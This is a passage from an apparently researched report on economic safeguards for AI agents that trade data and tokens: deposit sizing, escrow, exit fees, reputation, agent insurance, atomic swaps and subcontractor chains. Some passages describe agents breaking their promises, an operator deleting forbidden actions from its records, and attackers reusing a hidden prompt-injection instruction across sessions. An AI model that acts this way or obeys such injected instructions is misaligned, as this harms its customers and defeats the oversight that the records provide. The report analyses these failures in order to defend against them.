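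But the buyer that prepays gets nothing at first, and its 70 is at risk until the other sale goes through. S has no reason to cheat this buyer in the model, but a real S might take the 70 and disappear. The prepayment should therefore go into an escrow that refunds the buyer if the report doesn't become available by a deadline.

### Data swaps between competitors

Sometimes the other side's having the information does harm even if it keeps every promise. Two drug companies that swap research data may both gain, but each also strengthens a rival. Yang and Kandasamy (2026), in *Pairwise Exchanges of Freely Replicable Goods with Negative Externalities*, model this by adding 1 to an agent's payoff for each dataset it holds and subtracting β for each dataset a competitor holds. The more closely two agents compete, the higher β is, up to 1.

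When two agents swap one dataset each, each gains 1 − β, so they always want to trade. Every other competitor loses, because two of its rivals are now stronger. Suppose three agents have one dataset each and β is 0.6 for every pair. If every pair swaps, each agent gains 0.4 from each of its own two swaps but loses 1.2 from the swap between the other two, so all three end up 0.4 worse off.

An agent that refuses to swap while the other two trade loses 1.2, rather than the 0.4 it would lose by trading. Yang and Kandasamy's protocol, *CLEAR*, therefore ensures that an agent that joins does at least as well as it would by staying out while the others trade, but not that it does better than before anyone traded. The protocol proposes swaps between the weakest competitors first, so that agents don't reject one offer in the hope of a less dangerous partner. If the others accept all their proposals,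 an agent does best to accept its own too, and no pair wants another swap at the end.

The protocol relies on agents to report truthfully which datasets they hold. Yang and Kandasamy prove that no stable protocol can always make honest reporting the best choice. For example, an agent might hide a dataset and receive a second copy of it in a swap, using up an exchange that a rival needed.

They also assume that nobody passes on data received from others. Legal agreements and the threat of exclusion can deter known companies from doing so, but have little effect on an agent that can return under a new name. Before swapping, an agent should therefore count the harm it would suffer if all its competitors got the data. An atomic exchange ensures that it receives something in return, and swapping one dataset at a time limits how much it gives away before it learns that a partner has shared its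 data.

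## Setting deposits, penalties and insurance

The threat of exclusion does little to deter an agent that can return under a new name. A deposit still deters such an agent, because the agent pays it before the deal starts. The right size for the deposit depends on how much the agent could gain by defecting and how likely it is to lose the deposit if it does.

### How large a deposit has to be

Suppose an agent gains *g* by defecting and then loses its deposit *D* with probability *q*. Defecting costs it *qD* on average, so it loses money by defecting if

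*D* > *g*/*q*.

If B pays for the data report in advance, *g* is the extra 60 that S gains by keeping the money. The deposit must exceed 60 if S always loses it after cheating, or 120 if S loses it only half the time.

If S cheats by not making the report, it gains the 60 that the report would have cost. B cannot see this cost, but it can be no more than the price of 100, because S would not have agreed to sell at a loss. A deposit above 100/*q*, where *q* is the probability that S loses the deposit if it cheats, therefore deters S whatever the report costs. The deposit must exceed 100 if S always loses it for cheating, and 200 if S loses it half the time. It may need to be larger if someone else pays S to cheat. For example, if a rival of B's pays S 50 to withhold the report, S's gain from cheating, *g*, rises from 60 to 110.

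B also has to estimate *q*, which is harder. It depends on whether somebody notices the failure, proves it and finds the deposit still there. As with evaluators' bonds, each deposit should back only one deal.

A deposit that deters S doesn't necessarily protect B. If *q* is 0.5 and the deposit is 130, a self-interested S delivers. But if S defects anyway, perhaps because it works for a rival, B has a 50% chance of getting nothing back, so its loss bound is still 100.

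If an honest S can lose its deposit by mistake, with probability *w*, the deposit must exceed *g*/(*q* − *w*), because cheating then raises the chance of losing it by only *q* − *w*.

| Chance that a cheat loses the deposit | Chance that an honest S loses it | Deposit must exceed | Average cost of mistakes to an honest S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 133 | 6.67 |
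| 0.5 | 0.2 | 200 | 40 |

In the last row, mistakes use up the whole 40 that S hoped to earn. Raising the deposit further would make this worse, so B would need a more accurate way to identify cheats.

### When both sides lock money

*FileBounty* (2020) describes a system for selling files through a program on a blockchain, with deposits from both buyer and seller. It proves that deposits of the right size make honesty a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

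A simpler version has nobody to settle disputes. Each agent locks a deposit in a program, they trade outside it, and the program returns the deposits only if both confirm that the deal went well. *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, 2018) describes two early systems of this kind, BitHalo and BitBay. Suppose S delivers first, B pays afterwards, and each has locked 120.

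| What happens | Result for B | Result for S |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the agreement and confirm | +40 | +40 |
| B takes the report without paying, and S refuses to confirm | +20 | −180 |
| B takes the report without paying, and S confirms anyway | +140 | −60 |
| S never delivers, and one of them refuses to confirm | −120 | −120 |

If S refuses to confirm until it has the money, B earns 40 by paying and 20 by not paying, so B pays. B's deposit has to exceed the 100 that B could save by cheating. S has no reason to withhold the report, since B hasn't paid yet.

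The weak point is that S loses money by refusing to confirm. Once B has cheated, S can get its own 120 back by confirming, which leaves it at −60 instead of −180. If B thinks S cares only about money, it will expect S to confirm and won't pay. S can prevent this by giving its wallet a rule that S cannot override, which is to confirm only after 100 arrives. But B has to believe that the rule exists, so the protection still depends partly on what the agents believe about each other.

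An agent that is willing to lose its own deposit can also destroy the other's. If B takes the report, pays nothing and leaves both deposits locked, it still ends up 20 ahead, while S loses 180. Without deposits, S would have lost only the 60 it spent on the report, so S has to include its deposit in its loss bound. B's bound is 120, the amount of its own deposit, even though it pays only after delivery. Larger deposits deter self-interested agents better, but they also let a malicious agent do more damage.

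Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari propose a program that can settle some disputes itself. The buyer must know the hash of the correct file in advance and lock the price and a deposit. If the seller sends the wrong file, the buyer submits it as evidence and gets both back. If the buyer's complaint is false, the seller receives the price and the buyer loses the deposit. The program destroys most of the forfeited money, so neither agent profits by provoking a dispute. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari prove that honesty on both sides is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, however small the deposits.

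But their proof leaves out the possibility that B falsely accepts a bad delivery. Suppose each deposit is 50 and S sends data that nobody can decrypt. If B complains, the program destroys both deposits and the payment, and B loses 150. If B accepts, it gets its deposit back and loses only the price of 100. A self-interested B would therefore accept, and S would collect 100 for useless data. A malicious B can also stay silent after a good delivery, which costs S its deposit and the 60 it spent. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari acknowledge that they don't cover agents willing to take a loss to harm the other side. If B already knows the hash of what it is buying, a hash lock seems better, since S must reveal the right key to collect the money and neither agent needs a deposit.

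### Paying a fee to leave a deal

Even when both agents are honest, one may regret the deal. Suppose B agrees to buy the report and then learns that most of the buildings are no longer for sale, so the report will be worth only 30. If the contract binds B, B loses 70.

A *leveled commitment contract* lets either agent withdraw by paying the other a fee that they set in advance. With a fee of 15, B loses 15 instead of 70. If S finds that producing the report will cost it 130 instead of 60, it can also withdraw for 15 instead of losing 30. The fee caps what an agent loses by misjudging the deal, provided that it notices in time. Each agent should deposit its fee at the start, or the other may never collect it. B's fee should also rise as S works, because if S has already spent 40, a fee of 15 leaves it 25 short.

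Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, prove that leveled commitment contracts, which either side can leave for a set fee, can make deals possible that no binding contract could. In their example, a buyer and a seller can agree on a job now or wait for outside offers. The buyer's outside price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the seller's anything from 0 to 110. The buyer won't bind itself to pay more than 50, and the seller won't bind itself to accept less than 55. But both gain from a contract at 52.5 that the buyer can leave by paying 30 and the seller by paying 20. The buyer pays about 45.8 on average and the seller receives about 61.7, counting fees and outside deals, because each can still take a much better offer.

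#### Waiting for the other side to leave

An agent that wants to leave may wait, hoping that the other will leave first and pay the fee. In the example, the seller has to decide first. If it ignored the possibility that the buyer might leave, it would leave for any offer above 72.5, which is the contract price plus its fee. But there is a 22.5% chance that the buyer will find a price low enough to leave and pay the seller 30, so the seller stays unless its offer exceeds 87. Its fee of 20 deters it as much as a fee of 34.5 would if the buyer could not leave. For the seller to leave at any offer above 72.5, the agents would have to cut its fee to 8.75.

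Fees for leaving a contract should be lower than they would be if agents left as soon as it was worthwhile. If the fees are too high, both agents may stay in a contract that each would pay to escape. Sandholm and Lesser favour letting the agents decide in a fixed order, which makes the second agent's choice simple. If the agents decide at the same time, each should send its decision encrypted and reveal the key only after receiving the other's encrypted decision. This prevents the agent that answers last from pretending that it meant to stay and collecting the fee.

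A low fee can hurt an agent that misjudges how likely the other is to leave. In another of Sandholm and Lesser's examples, a seller gives up a guaranteed 55 for a contract at 60, which the buyer can leave by paying 10. The seller believes the buyer will never find a price low enough to make leaving worthwhile. The buyer actually has a 50% chance of finding one, so the seller receives only 35 on average. With a fee of 55, the seller would have received at least 55 whatever the buyer did.

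### Reputation as something to lose

B can use S's record to predict what S will do, but the record can also work like a deposit, because S loses it by cheating. The penalty is the future profit S would earn under its old name, minus what it would earn under a new one, plus the cost of the new identity. Suppose S would earn 150 under its old name and 100 under a new one, and a new identity costs 5. Cheating would then cost S 55, less than the 60 it would gain. If S would earn only 80 under a new name, cheating would cost it 75, so S would deliver.

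In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) modeled what happens to a community when its members can easily change names. Players meet a random partner each round and choose whether to cooperate or cheat, and everyone can look up the record of every name. If names are permanent, players cooperate apart from occasional mistakes, because a cheat can expect bad treatment in the next round. But when new names are free, a player who cheats comes back as a newcomer.

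The community can still discourage cheating by making newcomers pay *dues*. Established players exploit newcomers at first, and the newcomers accept this to build a record. In the market for data reports, a new seller might have to deliver its first two reports before payment and accept 25 for each. It would lose 70 on the two reports, which is more than the 60 a seller would gain by abandoning an established name.

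These dues fall on honest newcomers too. If newcomers replace a tenth of the players each round, the average gain per round falls from 1 to about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does much better in a large population with occasional mistakes or a few malicious players. If players instead trusted newcomers until somebody cheated and then all stopped cooperating, a single mistake would end cooperation.

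A market could instead charge an entry fee for each new name, but a fee high enough to deter rich agents from cheating may exclude poor ones. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, losing a given sum matters only a hundredth as much to wealthy players as to poor ones. The fee would have to be about 100 to cancel a wealthy player's gain of 1 from cheating, but a poor player can expect to gain at most about 10 from taking part.

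Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is an intermediary that gives each person only one name per market. With a suitable signature method, the intermediary can do this without learning which name belongs to whom. For autonomous agents, the limit would have to apply to owners, since an owner could otherwise replace one agent with another.

#### A better reputation can make cheating more tempting

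Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent whose reputation brings it more business, which raises both its honest earnings and the amount it can steal. Using rates from their simulations, suppose S handles 100 for its customers each period, earns a fee of 6 and could steal 70. If S values each period's income at 90% of the previous one, honest work is worth 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60 in total, so stealing brings S 10 more. If S would then have to buy a new identity that costs 20 and brings no further income, it stays honest. Once S's reputation lets it handle 1,000, stealing brings 100 more than honest work, so S cheats because a new identity still costs only 20.

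If S valued each period at 95% of the previous one, honest work would be worth 120 to S for every 100 it handled, and a growing reputation would make S safer. B can't see how patient S is, so it can't tell from a long record alone whether S has become safer.

A deposit that grows with the business is more reliable. Suppose S must lock up 15 for every 100 it handles, which costs it 3% of the deposit each period. Stealing then earns S 55 and honest work earns it 55.5, so it has no reason to steal even if a new identity is free. But Gatta and colleagues also find that honest agents work no harder when deposits rise, and may work less hard, because each extra customer brings them less profit. A market should therefore demand no larger a deposit than it needs. It should also record proven cheating against the agent's name, since an agent that can keep part of its reputation after cheating generally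 has more reason to cheat.

#### What the ERC-8004 feedback is worth

Agents already have a public reputation system in ERC-8004, a standard for registries that list agents and ratings of them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected data on more than 170,000 agents and 150,000 ratings from three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Only 3% to 15% of agents, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file that listed a service.

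On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of the ratings included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Owners may not rate their own agents, but they can get around this rule by using a new wallet. The typical agent needed just one more top rating to reach an average of 90, at a cost of $0.0027 to $0.055. Ratings have practically no upper or lower limit, so a single one can also ruin an agent's average. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring the average to zero.

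Depending on the blockchain, 59% to 91% of reviewers looked coordinated because their wallets were first funded from a shared source. Removing their ratings would leave 87% of the rated agents on Base with no ratings, compared with 78% on BNB Smart Chain and 16% on Ethereum. The test may also flag unrelated customers who bought their first coins from the same exchange, so the true share of coordinated reviewers could be lower.

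S loses almost nothing by abandoning such a record, because S can rebuild it for a few cents and an enemy can destroy it even if S behaves well. Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a verified payment or task, and making a score more expensive to influence when more money depends on it.

### Insurance from a shared reserve

Insurance can compensate B for some failures that deposits and reputation do not prevent. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* proposes a system in which the company that operates an agent registers a promise on a blockchain. For example, S's operator could promise that S will show B's questions only to an agreed data supplier. The operator sets a fixed payout and deposits a reserve, which a program on the blockchain holds.

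B can claim the payout if S's recorded actions break the promise, or if the operator fails to produce records that match the stored hashes. B has to put up a bond, which goes to the operator if the claim fails. A program must be able to check the promise, so B can't claim for poor analysis by S. The payout doesn't depend on B's loss. If B loses 500 and the payout is 100, B bears the other 400.

The arrangement is closer to a shared deposit than to ordinary insurance, since the operator's own money pays every claim. Suppose the reserve is 1,000 and each payout is 100. The program sets aside 100 whenever a user files a claim, so the eleventh claim has to wait until somebody adds money or an earlier claim fails. The operator has no obligation to add money. The proposal has no method for calculating the right size for the reserve.

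A dishonest operator can also empty the reserve by repeatedly making its agent break the promise in the operator's own sessions and claiming the payouts before any customer files a claim. B can check the reserve before starting, but the money may be gone by the time B needs it. The proposal relies on the operator's reputation to prevent this, which is weak protection if the operator can return under a new name.

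#### How well the insurance detected violations

The researchers tested the system on three sets of tasks, in which 709 runs contained a violation or a successful attack.

| | Original records | Records with more detail |
|---|---|---|
| All violating runs detected | 63.6% | 79.8% |
| Violating customer-service runs detected | 18% | 60% |
| False alarms in runs without a violation | 6.7% | 7.4% |

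The detailed records included the user's approval of each exact action. Without these records, the program had to rely on data that often left out what the user had said in conversation.

With these rates in the deposit formula, the payout would have to exceed 60/(0.636 − 0.067), or about 105, to deter a cheat that gains 60 when the original records are used. For the customer-service tasks alone, where false alarms were rarer, it would have to exceed about 375. Both figures assume that every customer notices the problem and files a claim. They may be too low for deliberate fraud, because most of the violations in the tests were agents' mistakes or the work of outside attackers, whereas an operator that planned to cheat could choose actions that the records don't show.

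The researchers also filed 16 claims on the main network of the Base blockchain. In two of them, the operator had deleted a forbidden action from its records before storing their hash. One customer had no independent evidence and lost. The other won because it had kept a signed code that the system sends after each action, and the operator's records no longer matched that code. B should therefore save these codes during the deal.

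### When many claims arrive together

A small reserve can cover many deals only if the deals fail independently. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of causing a claim for 100. They cause ten claims on average, and a reserve of 2,000 covers twenty. If the failures are independent, the reserve runs short less than once in 500 times.

Now suppose all 1,000 agents run the same model, and there is a 1% chance of a flaw that makes them all fail together. The average is still ten claims, but if the flaw occurs there are 1,000. The first twenty customers receive their money and the other 980 wait. An operator that looked only at the average would see no difference between the two cases.

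In the customer-service tests, GLM-4.7-Flash broke at least one rule in 123 of 164 runs and Qwen3-30B-A3B in 151 of 163. An operator that insured either model would face claims from most of its customers, so a reserve sized for rare failures would soon run out. The tests did not measure how often agents fail at the same time.

Attackers can make this worse. The proposal pays customers even if they tricked the agent into breaking its promise, on the grounds that an agent should keep its promises regardless. An attacker who finds a hidden instruction that works on one model can reuse it and collect a payout every session, ahead of honest customers. The same instruction may work against every other operator that uses the model.

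An insurer could spread its risk over several models, but that may help less than expected if models from different developers make the same mistakes, as Kohli's AI judges often did.

B can at least compare the reserve with the number of sessions it has to cover, since the operator registers both on the blockchain. Customers can usually claim for 30 days after a session ends, so sessions that ended within that period count too. If a reserve of 1,000 covers 200 sessions with a payout of 100 each, it can pay only one customer in twenty. To guarantee every payout, the operator would have to set aside 100 per session, or 20,000, which amounts to a separate deposit for each deal.

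## Adding up the cost in fees, locked money, delay and lost deals

Protection costs money even when both agents are honest. For a single deal, the total is

*C* = *F* + *K* + *MiT* + *D* + *L*.

*F* is the fees and *K* is the cost of checking the work. *M* is the amount of locked money, *i* the yearly interest rate and *T* the time in years, so *MiT* is the interest the owner gives up. *D* is the value lost to delay. *L* is what the two agents lose on average because an evaluator refuses good work or one of them abandons the deal.

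Suppose B buys the data report through an escrow. S needs a day to make the report, and the evaluator needs another to check it.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Escrow fee | 2 |
| Evaluator's charge | 1 |
| Interest on 100 for two days at 10% a year | 0.05 |
| One day's delay, if the report loses 1 in value per day | 1 |
| Refusals, if the evaluator rejects 2% of good reports | 2.80 |
| Total | 6.85 |

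Each refusal costs 140, because both agents miss a gain of 40 and S also loses the 60 it spent.

Locking 100 for one day costs about 0.03, so the escrow fee of 2 equals 73 days of interest. B therefore saves more by finding a cheaper escrow or a more accurate evaluator than by shortening the lock. The difference is even larger for small purchases if the fee is fixed, because two days of interest on a price of 1 is 0.0005, while a fee of 2 is twice the price.

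The 10% rate suits an agent with money to spare. But suppose S has only 30 available, must spend 30 on data for each report, and earns 40 a day by making one report after another. If somebody ties up that 30 for two days, S loses 80 in earnings, compared with 0.02 in interest at the 10% rate. For an agent this short of money, *i* should be the rate the money would have earned in its business.

### Four ways to buy the report

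The comparison below rests on these assumptions:

- S needs a day to make the report, and messages and payments arrive at once.
- The evaluator always answers within a day. Together with the escrow it costs 3.
- In the five-part split, B needs an hour to check each part, and each part costs 0.50 in fees and checking. B can use every part separately and has an exit cost of 12. Its first payment is 15, as in the earlier schedule.
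- In the last arrangement, each agent deposits 50, which goes to the other if it breaks the agreement.
- The losses leave out fees, interest, missed gains and any harm from acting on false figures.

| Arrangement | B's worst loss | S's worst loss | Fees and checking | Messages | Time | Money locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance payment | 100 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 day | None |
| Escrow | 0, or 100 if the evaluator errs | 0, or 60 if the evaluator errs | 3 | 5 | 2 days | 100 for 2 days |
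| Five-part split | 15 | 0 | 2.50 | 11 | 1 day 5 hours | None |
| Escrow with two deposits | 0, or 150 if the evaluator errs | 0, or 110 if the evaluator errs | 3 | 7 | 2 days | 200 for 2 days |

The messages include every transfer of money, files or verdicts, but not the negotiation.

The split looks attractive here because B can use each part separately. If B needs all five parts, its worst loss rises from 15 to 88, and the escrow is probably better.

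The two deposits add only 0.05 in interest. If S fails to deliver, B receives 50, which more than covers its missed gain of 40. But the deposits also make a wrong ruling cost either agent 50 more, so they are worth using only if the evaluator is rarely wrong.

### What the blockchain charges

On Ethereum, users pay for *gas*, a unit of computation. Its price varies, so the same operation can cost much more in one year than in another. Opening a FairSwap exchange cost $349 in December 2021, which matches the 1.5 million gas that Lohr and colleagues measured in their own tests. At the prices that Li and colleagues assumed in 2026, that much gas would cost $60.

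The table uses those 2026 prices, at which 1,000 gas costs 4 cents. The first three gas figures come from Li and colleagues, and the other three come from Sun and colleagues. Both groups used local test blockchains.

| Operation | Gas | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Opening and closing an A402 channel | 83,687 | $3.35 |
| Using an A402 vault that settles many channels together | 51,336 | $2.05 |
| 100 x402 payments | 2,375,580 | $95.02 |
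| An evaluator's approval in ERC-8183 | 81,523 | $3.26 |
| A program's check of a 5.6-kilobyte document | 247,870 | $9.91 |
| A program's check of a 42-kilobyte document | 1,702,640 | $68.11 |

The A402 costs stay the same however many purchases the two agents make. The x402 figure is less realistic because it assumes a separate payment on Ethereum's main network for every request, at a cost of $0.94 each. Most real x402 payments are for under 10 cents, so those buyers must be using cheaper networks. A lower gas price reduces the cost of both methods in proportion, so a channel is still worth opening if the agents make at least three purchases, when it uses less gas than separate payments.

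Closing the channel costs more if the agents stop cooperating. A buyer that has to close it alone pays $4.59 instead of $2.31, and a seller pays $4.67.

The checks in the last two rows only computed a document's hash. Between the smallest and largest documents, each extra kilobyte added about $1.60, so a one-megabyte report with charts would cost around $1,600 to check this way. For a report priced at $100, B would have to run the check elsewhere and put only the verdict on the blockchain, which means relying on an evaluator again.

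### How long payment takes

Li and colleagues tested A402's speed with 100 simulated buyers on one server with 192 processor cores. The simulated service had a delay of 200 milliseconds, and each network link added 10 more. Requests took 341 milliseconds on average at the lowest load and 370 at the highest. The system handled up to 2,875 requests a second.

For the comparison with x402, they used published figures for how long blockchains take to make a payment final, instead of running x402 themselves. Those times are about 13 seconds on Solana, 13 minutes on Ethereum and an hour on Bitcoin. A seller that accepts a payment before then can respond much sooner but risks not being paid.

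Producing a zero-knowledge proof can take much longer than making a payment. Sun and colleagues make an honest seller's payment depend on the time and cost of producing the proof, but they don't measure either. S should time a proof on its own hardware before it agrees to a deadline. If the proof takes six hours and the escrow expires in five, S loses the 60 it spent on a good report.

Challenge periods are often even longer. In the insurance proposal described earlier, customers have 30 days to file a claim, and an operator has three days to answer it. Locking 100 for three days costs 0.08, and locking it for 30 days costs 0.82. Either cost is affordable on a purchase of 100, but an agent that needs the money for its next job may not be able to wait.

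### The free option

A lock also gives one agent time to change its mind while the other is committed. In the earlier swap, S locks tokens for 48 hours and B then locks 100 for 24 hours. S holds the key and can wait almost a full day before using it.

Suppose the tokens are worth 100 when B locks its money and are equally likely to be worth 90 or 110 a day later. If they fall to 90, S completes the swap and collects 100. If they rise to 110, S lets both locks expire and keeps the tokens. S ends up with 105 on average. B gets either tokens worth 90 or its own 100 back, so it loses 5 on average even though the swap is atomic in both cases.

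S has an *option*, the right but not the obligation to trade at a fixed price until a set date, for which buyers normally pay a premium. Han, Lin and Yu prove in *On the optionality and fairness of Atomic Swaps* that a swap is equivalent to an option without the premium. *EIP-2266*, a proposed Ethereum standard based on this work, puts the possible profit at 1% to 2.3% with locks of 24 and 48 hours, compared with 0.3% in the stock market. On a swap of 100, the option is worth at least 18 times two days' interest, so it belongs in *L*.

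B also has an option until it locks its money, because it can do nothing if the tokens' price falls while S's lock is in place. *Open problems in cross-chain protocols* (2021) notes that in that case the agent that moves first, here S, pays one fee to lock its tokens and another to get them back.

#### How the option affects completion

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cross-Chain Atomic Swaps with HTLCs* (Xu, Ackerer and Dubovitskaya, 2020) models two agents that watch the price and abandon the swap whenever that benefits them. In the paper's main example, prices typically move by 10% an hour, and each agent values a completed swap 30% above the market value of what it receives. If we ignore interest and price trends, the agent with the key completes the swap unless the asset it is due to receive has lost more than about 23% of its value.

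The other agent leaves before locking anything if the price of its own tokens has risen or fallen a lot. After a large rise, it wants to keep them. After a large fall, it expects the agent with the key to leave later, so locking them would be pointless.

In the model, swaps complete less often when prices are more volatile or the blockchains are slower. They complete more often when both agents put up deposits, or when they can adjust the amounts as the price moves. The deposits depend on a service that monitors both blockchains and determines which agent abandoned the swap, and Xu and colleagues knew of none that could do this. The model also assumes that each agent decides as soon as its turn comes. Real agents can wait, so they probably abandon more swaps than the agents in the model do.

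The same problem can arise with the data report. Once B has put 100 in escrow, S can wait until the deadline to see whether another customer offers more. If there is a 10% chance that S drops B's job for a better one, B's expected gain falls from 40 to 36, even though B gets its 100 back if that happens.

#### Charging for the option

The simplest remedy is to charge the agent that backs out of a swap. *4-Swap* (Singh, Ribeiro and Mandal, 2025) reviews designs in which each agent puts up a premium as well as the item it is swapping. Suppose S puts up a premium of 5 and B puts up 2. If S backs out after both have locked their items, B receives the 5 and S receives the 2, so S loses 3 overall. If B backs out after S has locked its item, S receives B's 2.

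A net premium of 3 keeps S in the swap if the tokens have risen by less than 3. If they have risen by 10, S still leaves, but B receives 3 for waiting.

An ordinary swap takes four blockchain transactions, but a 2021 design with premiums needs six because the agents lock their premiums separately. Locking them separately also lets one agent leave just after the other has locked its premium. Singh and colleagues combine each premium with an item, which brings the number of transactions back to four, but each agent must already own some of the currency it wants to receive. Their design also doesn't cover cases where *miners*, who choose which transactions go on the blockchain, pay an agent to cheat.

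*Towards faster settlement in HTLC-based Cross-Chain Atomic Swaps* (Mazumdar, 2022) adds a way to cancel a swap. An agent that no longer wants the deal can release the other agent's money at once, and pays a penalty only if it leaves the other waiting. Singh and colleagues count up to eight transactions for this approach, so it suits large swaps better than small ones.

*Transferable Cross-Chain Options* (2022) credits Robinson with another idea, which is to split a swap into many tiny ones. If a swap of 100 is split into ten swaps of 10, B has only 10 locked at a time and can stop after the first one that S abandons. But if each tiny swap takes as long as the original, the whole exchange takes ten times as long, and S gets a new option in each round.

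### Swaps among several agents

Sometimes no two agents want what the other has. Suppose B has money and wants tokens, S has tokens and wants computing credits, and a third agent, T, has credits and wants money. They can arrange a three-way swap with one key, which B chooses:

1. B locks its money for T, with a deadline six hours away.
2. T locks its credits for S under the same hash, with a deadline five hours away.
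3. S locks its tokens for B, with a deadline four hours away.
4. B reveals the key to collect the tokens. S can then use it to collect the credits, and T can use it to collect the money.

As in a two-way swap, the staggered deadlines give each agent time to use the key after the previous agent has used it. Here, each agent has at least an hour.

B now has a free option against two agents instead of one. S and T can also leave before they lock anything, so more agents mean more chances for the swap to fail. *Failure is (literally) an Option* (2021), a paper on swaps between blockchains, contrasts swaps, where walking away may be the most profitable choice, with older database protocols, which assume that every participant wants the transaction to succeed.

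### Chains of subcontractors

Agents that subcontract also need staggered deadlines. B may hire S for the report, S may hire T to collect rents, and T may buy raw records from another agent, U. S can't deliver until T has delivered, so each agent's deadline has to be later than its subcontractor's.

Suppose each of the three buyers locks 100, and the deadlines are 4, 5 and 6 hours away. The same sum then stays locked for 15 hours in total, compared with 4 if B could buy directly from U. With *n* links, a first deadline of *d* hours and a gap of *g* hours between deadlines, the total is

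*nd* + *gn*(*n* − 1)/2.

A chain of ten links with the same gaps locks the sum for 85 hours in total, and a chain of twenty locks it for 270, more than three times as long.

The gaps between deadlines have to cover the slowest case. An hour is enough for a payment to become final on Ethereum but barely enough on Bitcoin. If S needs two hours to turn the rents into a report and the evaluator needs one, S's deadline must be at least three hours after T's.

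The agents should also leave time for a second attempt. Sun and colleagues simulated deals in which an evaluator approved the work on one blockchain and a program made the payment on another. An approval had to reach the second blockchain by step 12, and delivering it could take 10 steps, so if the first approval was faulty, the seller needed a new one by step 2. That was the same step in which the evaluator made its decision. Even with all the researchers' improvements, sellers missed the payment deadline in 5 of 11 cases in which they had done good work that a program could check. In those 5 cases, the system never requested a new approval after receiving a faulty one. The researchers chose the cases, so the numbers don't show how often this happens in practice.

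#### When one link stalls

In a real chain, the sums usually get smaller further down. Suppose B has locked 100 for S, S has locked 30 for T, and T has locked 10 for U. If U stops responding, the failure of a deal worth 10 ties up a total of 140. T gets its money back after four hours, S after five and B after six.

The interest comes to less than 0.01, but B and S each miss a gain of 40. S also loses whatever it has already spent on its share of the work, and it can't use its 30 for another job in the meantime.

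An attacker that controls the first buyer and the last seller in a chain can cause such stalls deliberately, by getting everyone in between to lock money and then doing nothing. Mazumdar measures the resulting loss as the amount multiplied by the time it stays locked. In the ten-link chain, the attacker would lock 100 for 13 hours, while the other agents' locks would add up to 100 for 72 hours. All the money comes back, so without a premium or a fee the attack costs almost nothing.

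#### Why limits on single deals are not enough

A chain can also break an assumption behind a loss bound. Suppose S has given B a deposit of 50, which it expects to lose only if it chooses not to deliver. If U's failure prevents S from delivering, S may lose the deposit anyway. S might recover only 15 from T's deposit, which covers a job worth 30, leaving S 35 worse off even though it did nothing wrong.

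Suppose 200 sellers buy their records from U, and each has limited its direct exposure to U to 10. U can take at most 2,000 from them in total. But if U shuts down and all 200 miss their deadlines, they could owe their buyers 10,000 in deposits, five times that amount, even though every agent has kept to its own limits.

S could ask T for a deposit of 50, to match what S owes B. T would then have to ask U for the same deposit, which is a lot for a purchase of 10, and U might refuse. S could instead arrange a second supplier, or have B agree that a supplier's failure excuses S. The last option would shift the loss to B, who would get neither the report nor the compensation. A buyer can at least ask how many subcontractors a job involves and whether its other sellers depend on the same ones.

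### When to reduce the protection

With the escrow costs from the start of this section, B gains 40 from an honest S by paying in advance and about 35 by using escrow. If S doesn't deliver, B loses 100 by paying in advance and 3 by using escrow. So escrow costs B about 5 when S delivers and saves it 97 when S doesn't. Paying in advance is better on average only if the probability that S delivers is above about 0.95. The earlier break-even of 0.98 counted only the fee.

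B can estimate that probability from S's record. If B starts with no opinion about S, a simple estimate after *n* deliveries without a failure is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 20 such deliveries, it is 0.955, just above the break-even.

But deliveries made under escrow are weak evidence of honesty, because S could not have kept the money without delivering. They mainly show that S can do the work. To find out whether S is honest when it could profit from cheating, B has to let S hold some money without protection.

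B can start with orders of 10, paid in advance. The escrow and the evaluator would cost 3 on each order, so B loses little by going without them. If every order goes well, B can raise the next one by up to 40%, and seven increases of 40% bring the order from 10 to just over 100. If B gains 40% of the price on each order, its earlier gains cover all but 10 of any later loss. As before, this works only if B needs the smaller reports.

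After eight good orders, the estimate would still be only 0.9, below the break-even for a purchase of 100. B can cover the loss from a defection by then, but escrow is still the better choice on average until the record is longer.

B should go back to the lower limit if S misses a delivery, changes owner or switches to a different AI model, since the old record may no longer apply. B should also cap the total it has at risk across all sellers, because twenty trusted sellers that each hold 100 can together cost it 2,000 if they all depend on the same supplier and that supplier fails.

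## Testing the arrangement with AI agents

The loss bounds so far are calculated on the assumption that the escrow, the evaluator and the payment software work as described. B can check this before it risks 100 by running the deal on a test network with play money. The test should use the same AI models and instructions as the real deal, because in the trust-game studies, changing only the description of the other player could change how much an agent risked.

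### A test plan for the data report

| Test | What happens in the test | Result if the escrow works |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agents | S sends a good report on time | S receives 100 and B receives the report |
| Careless seller | S sends a report with several outdated figures | The evaluator rejects it and B gets its money back |
| Hostile seller | S tries to cost B as much as it can, even at its own expense | B loses no more than its loss bound |
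| Hostile buyer | B disputes a good report | S still receives 100 |
| Silence | The evaluator never answers | S can start the check itself |
| Late delivery | S submits just before the deadline, and in another run just after it | The evaluator has time to decide on the early file, and B gets a refund for the late one |
| Altered evidence | The tester changes one of the records behind the report | The evaluator rejects the report |
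| Substituted work | S swaps the file after submitting its hash | The hashes differ, so the evaluator rejects the file |

A careless seller is harder to imitate than a dishonest one, because much of its work is good. *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated coffee market for LLM agents, includes one farm that ships reliably and another that produces more cheaply but often ships late or short. The buyers have to learn from experience which farm is reliable. B's owner could set up two sellers like these and measure how much B loses before it switches.

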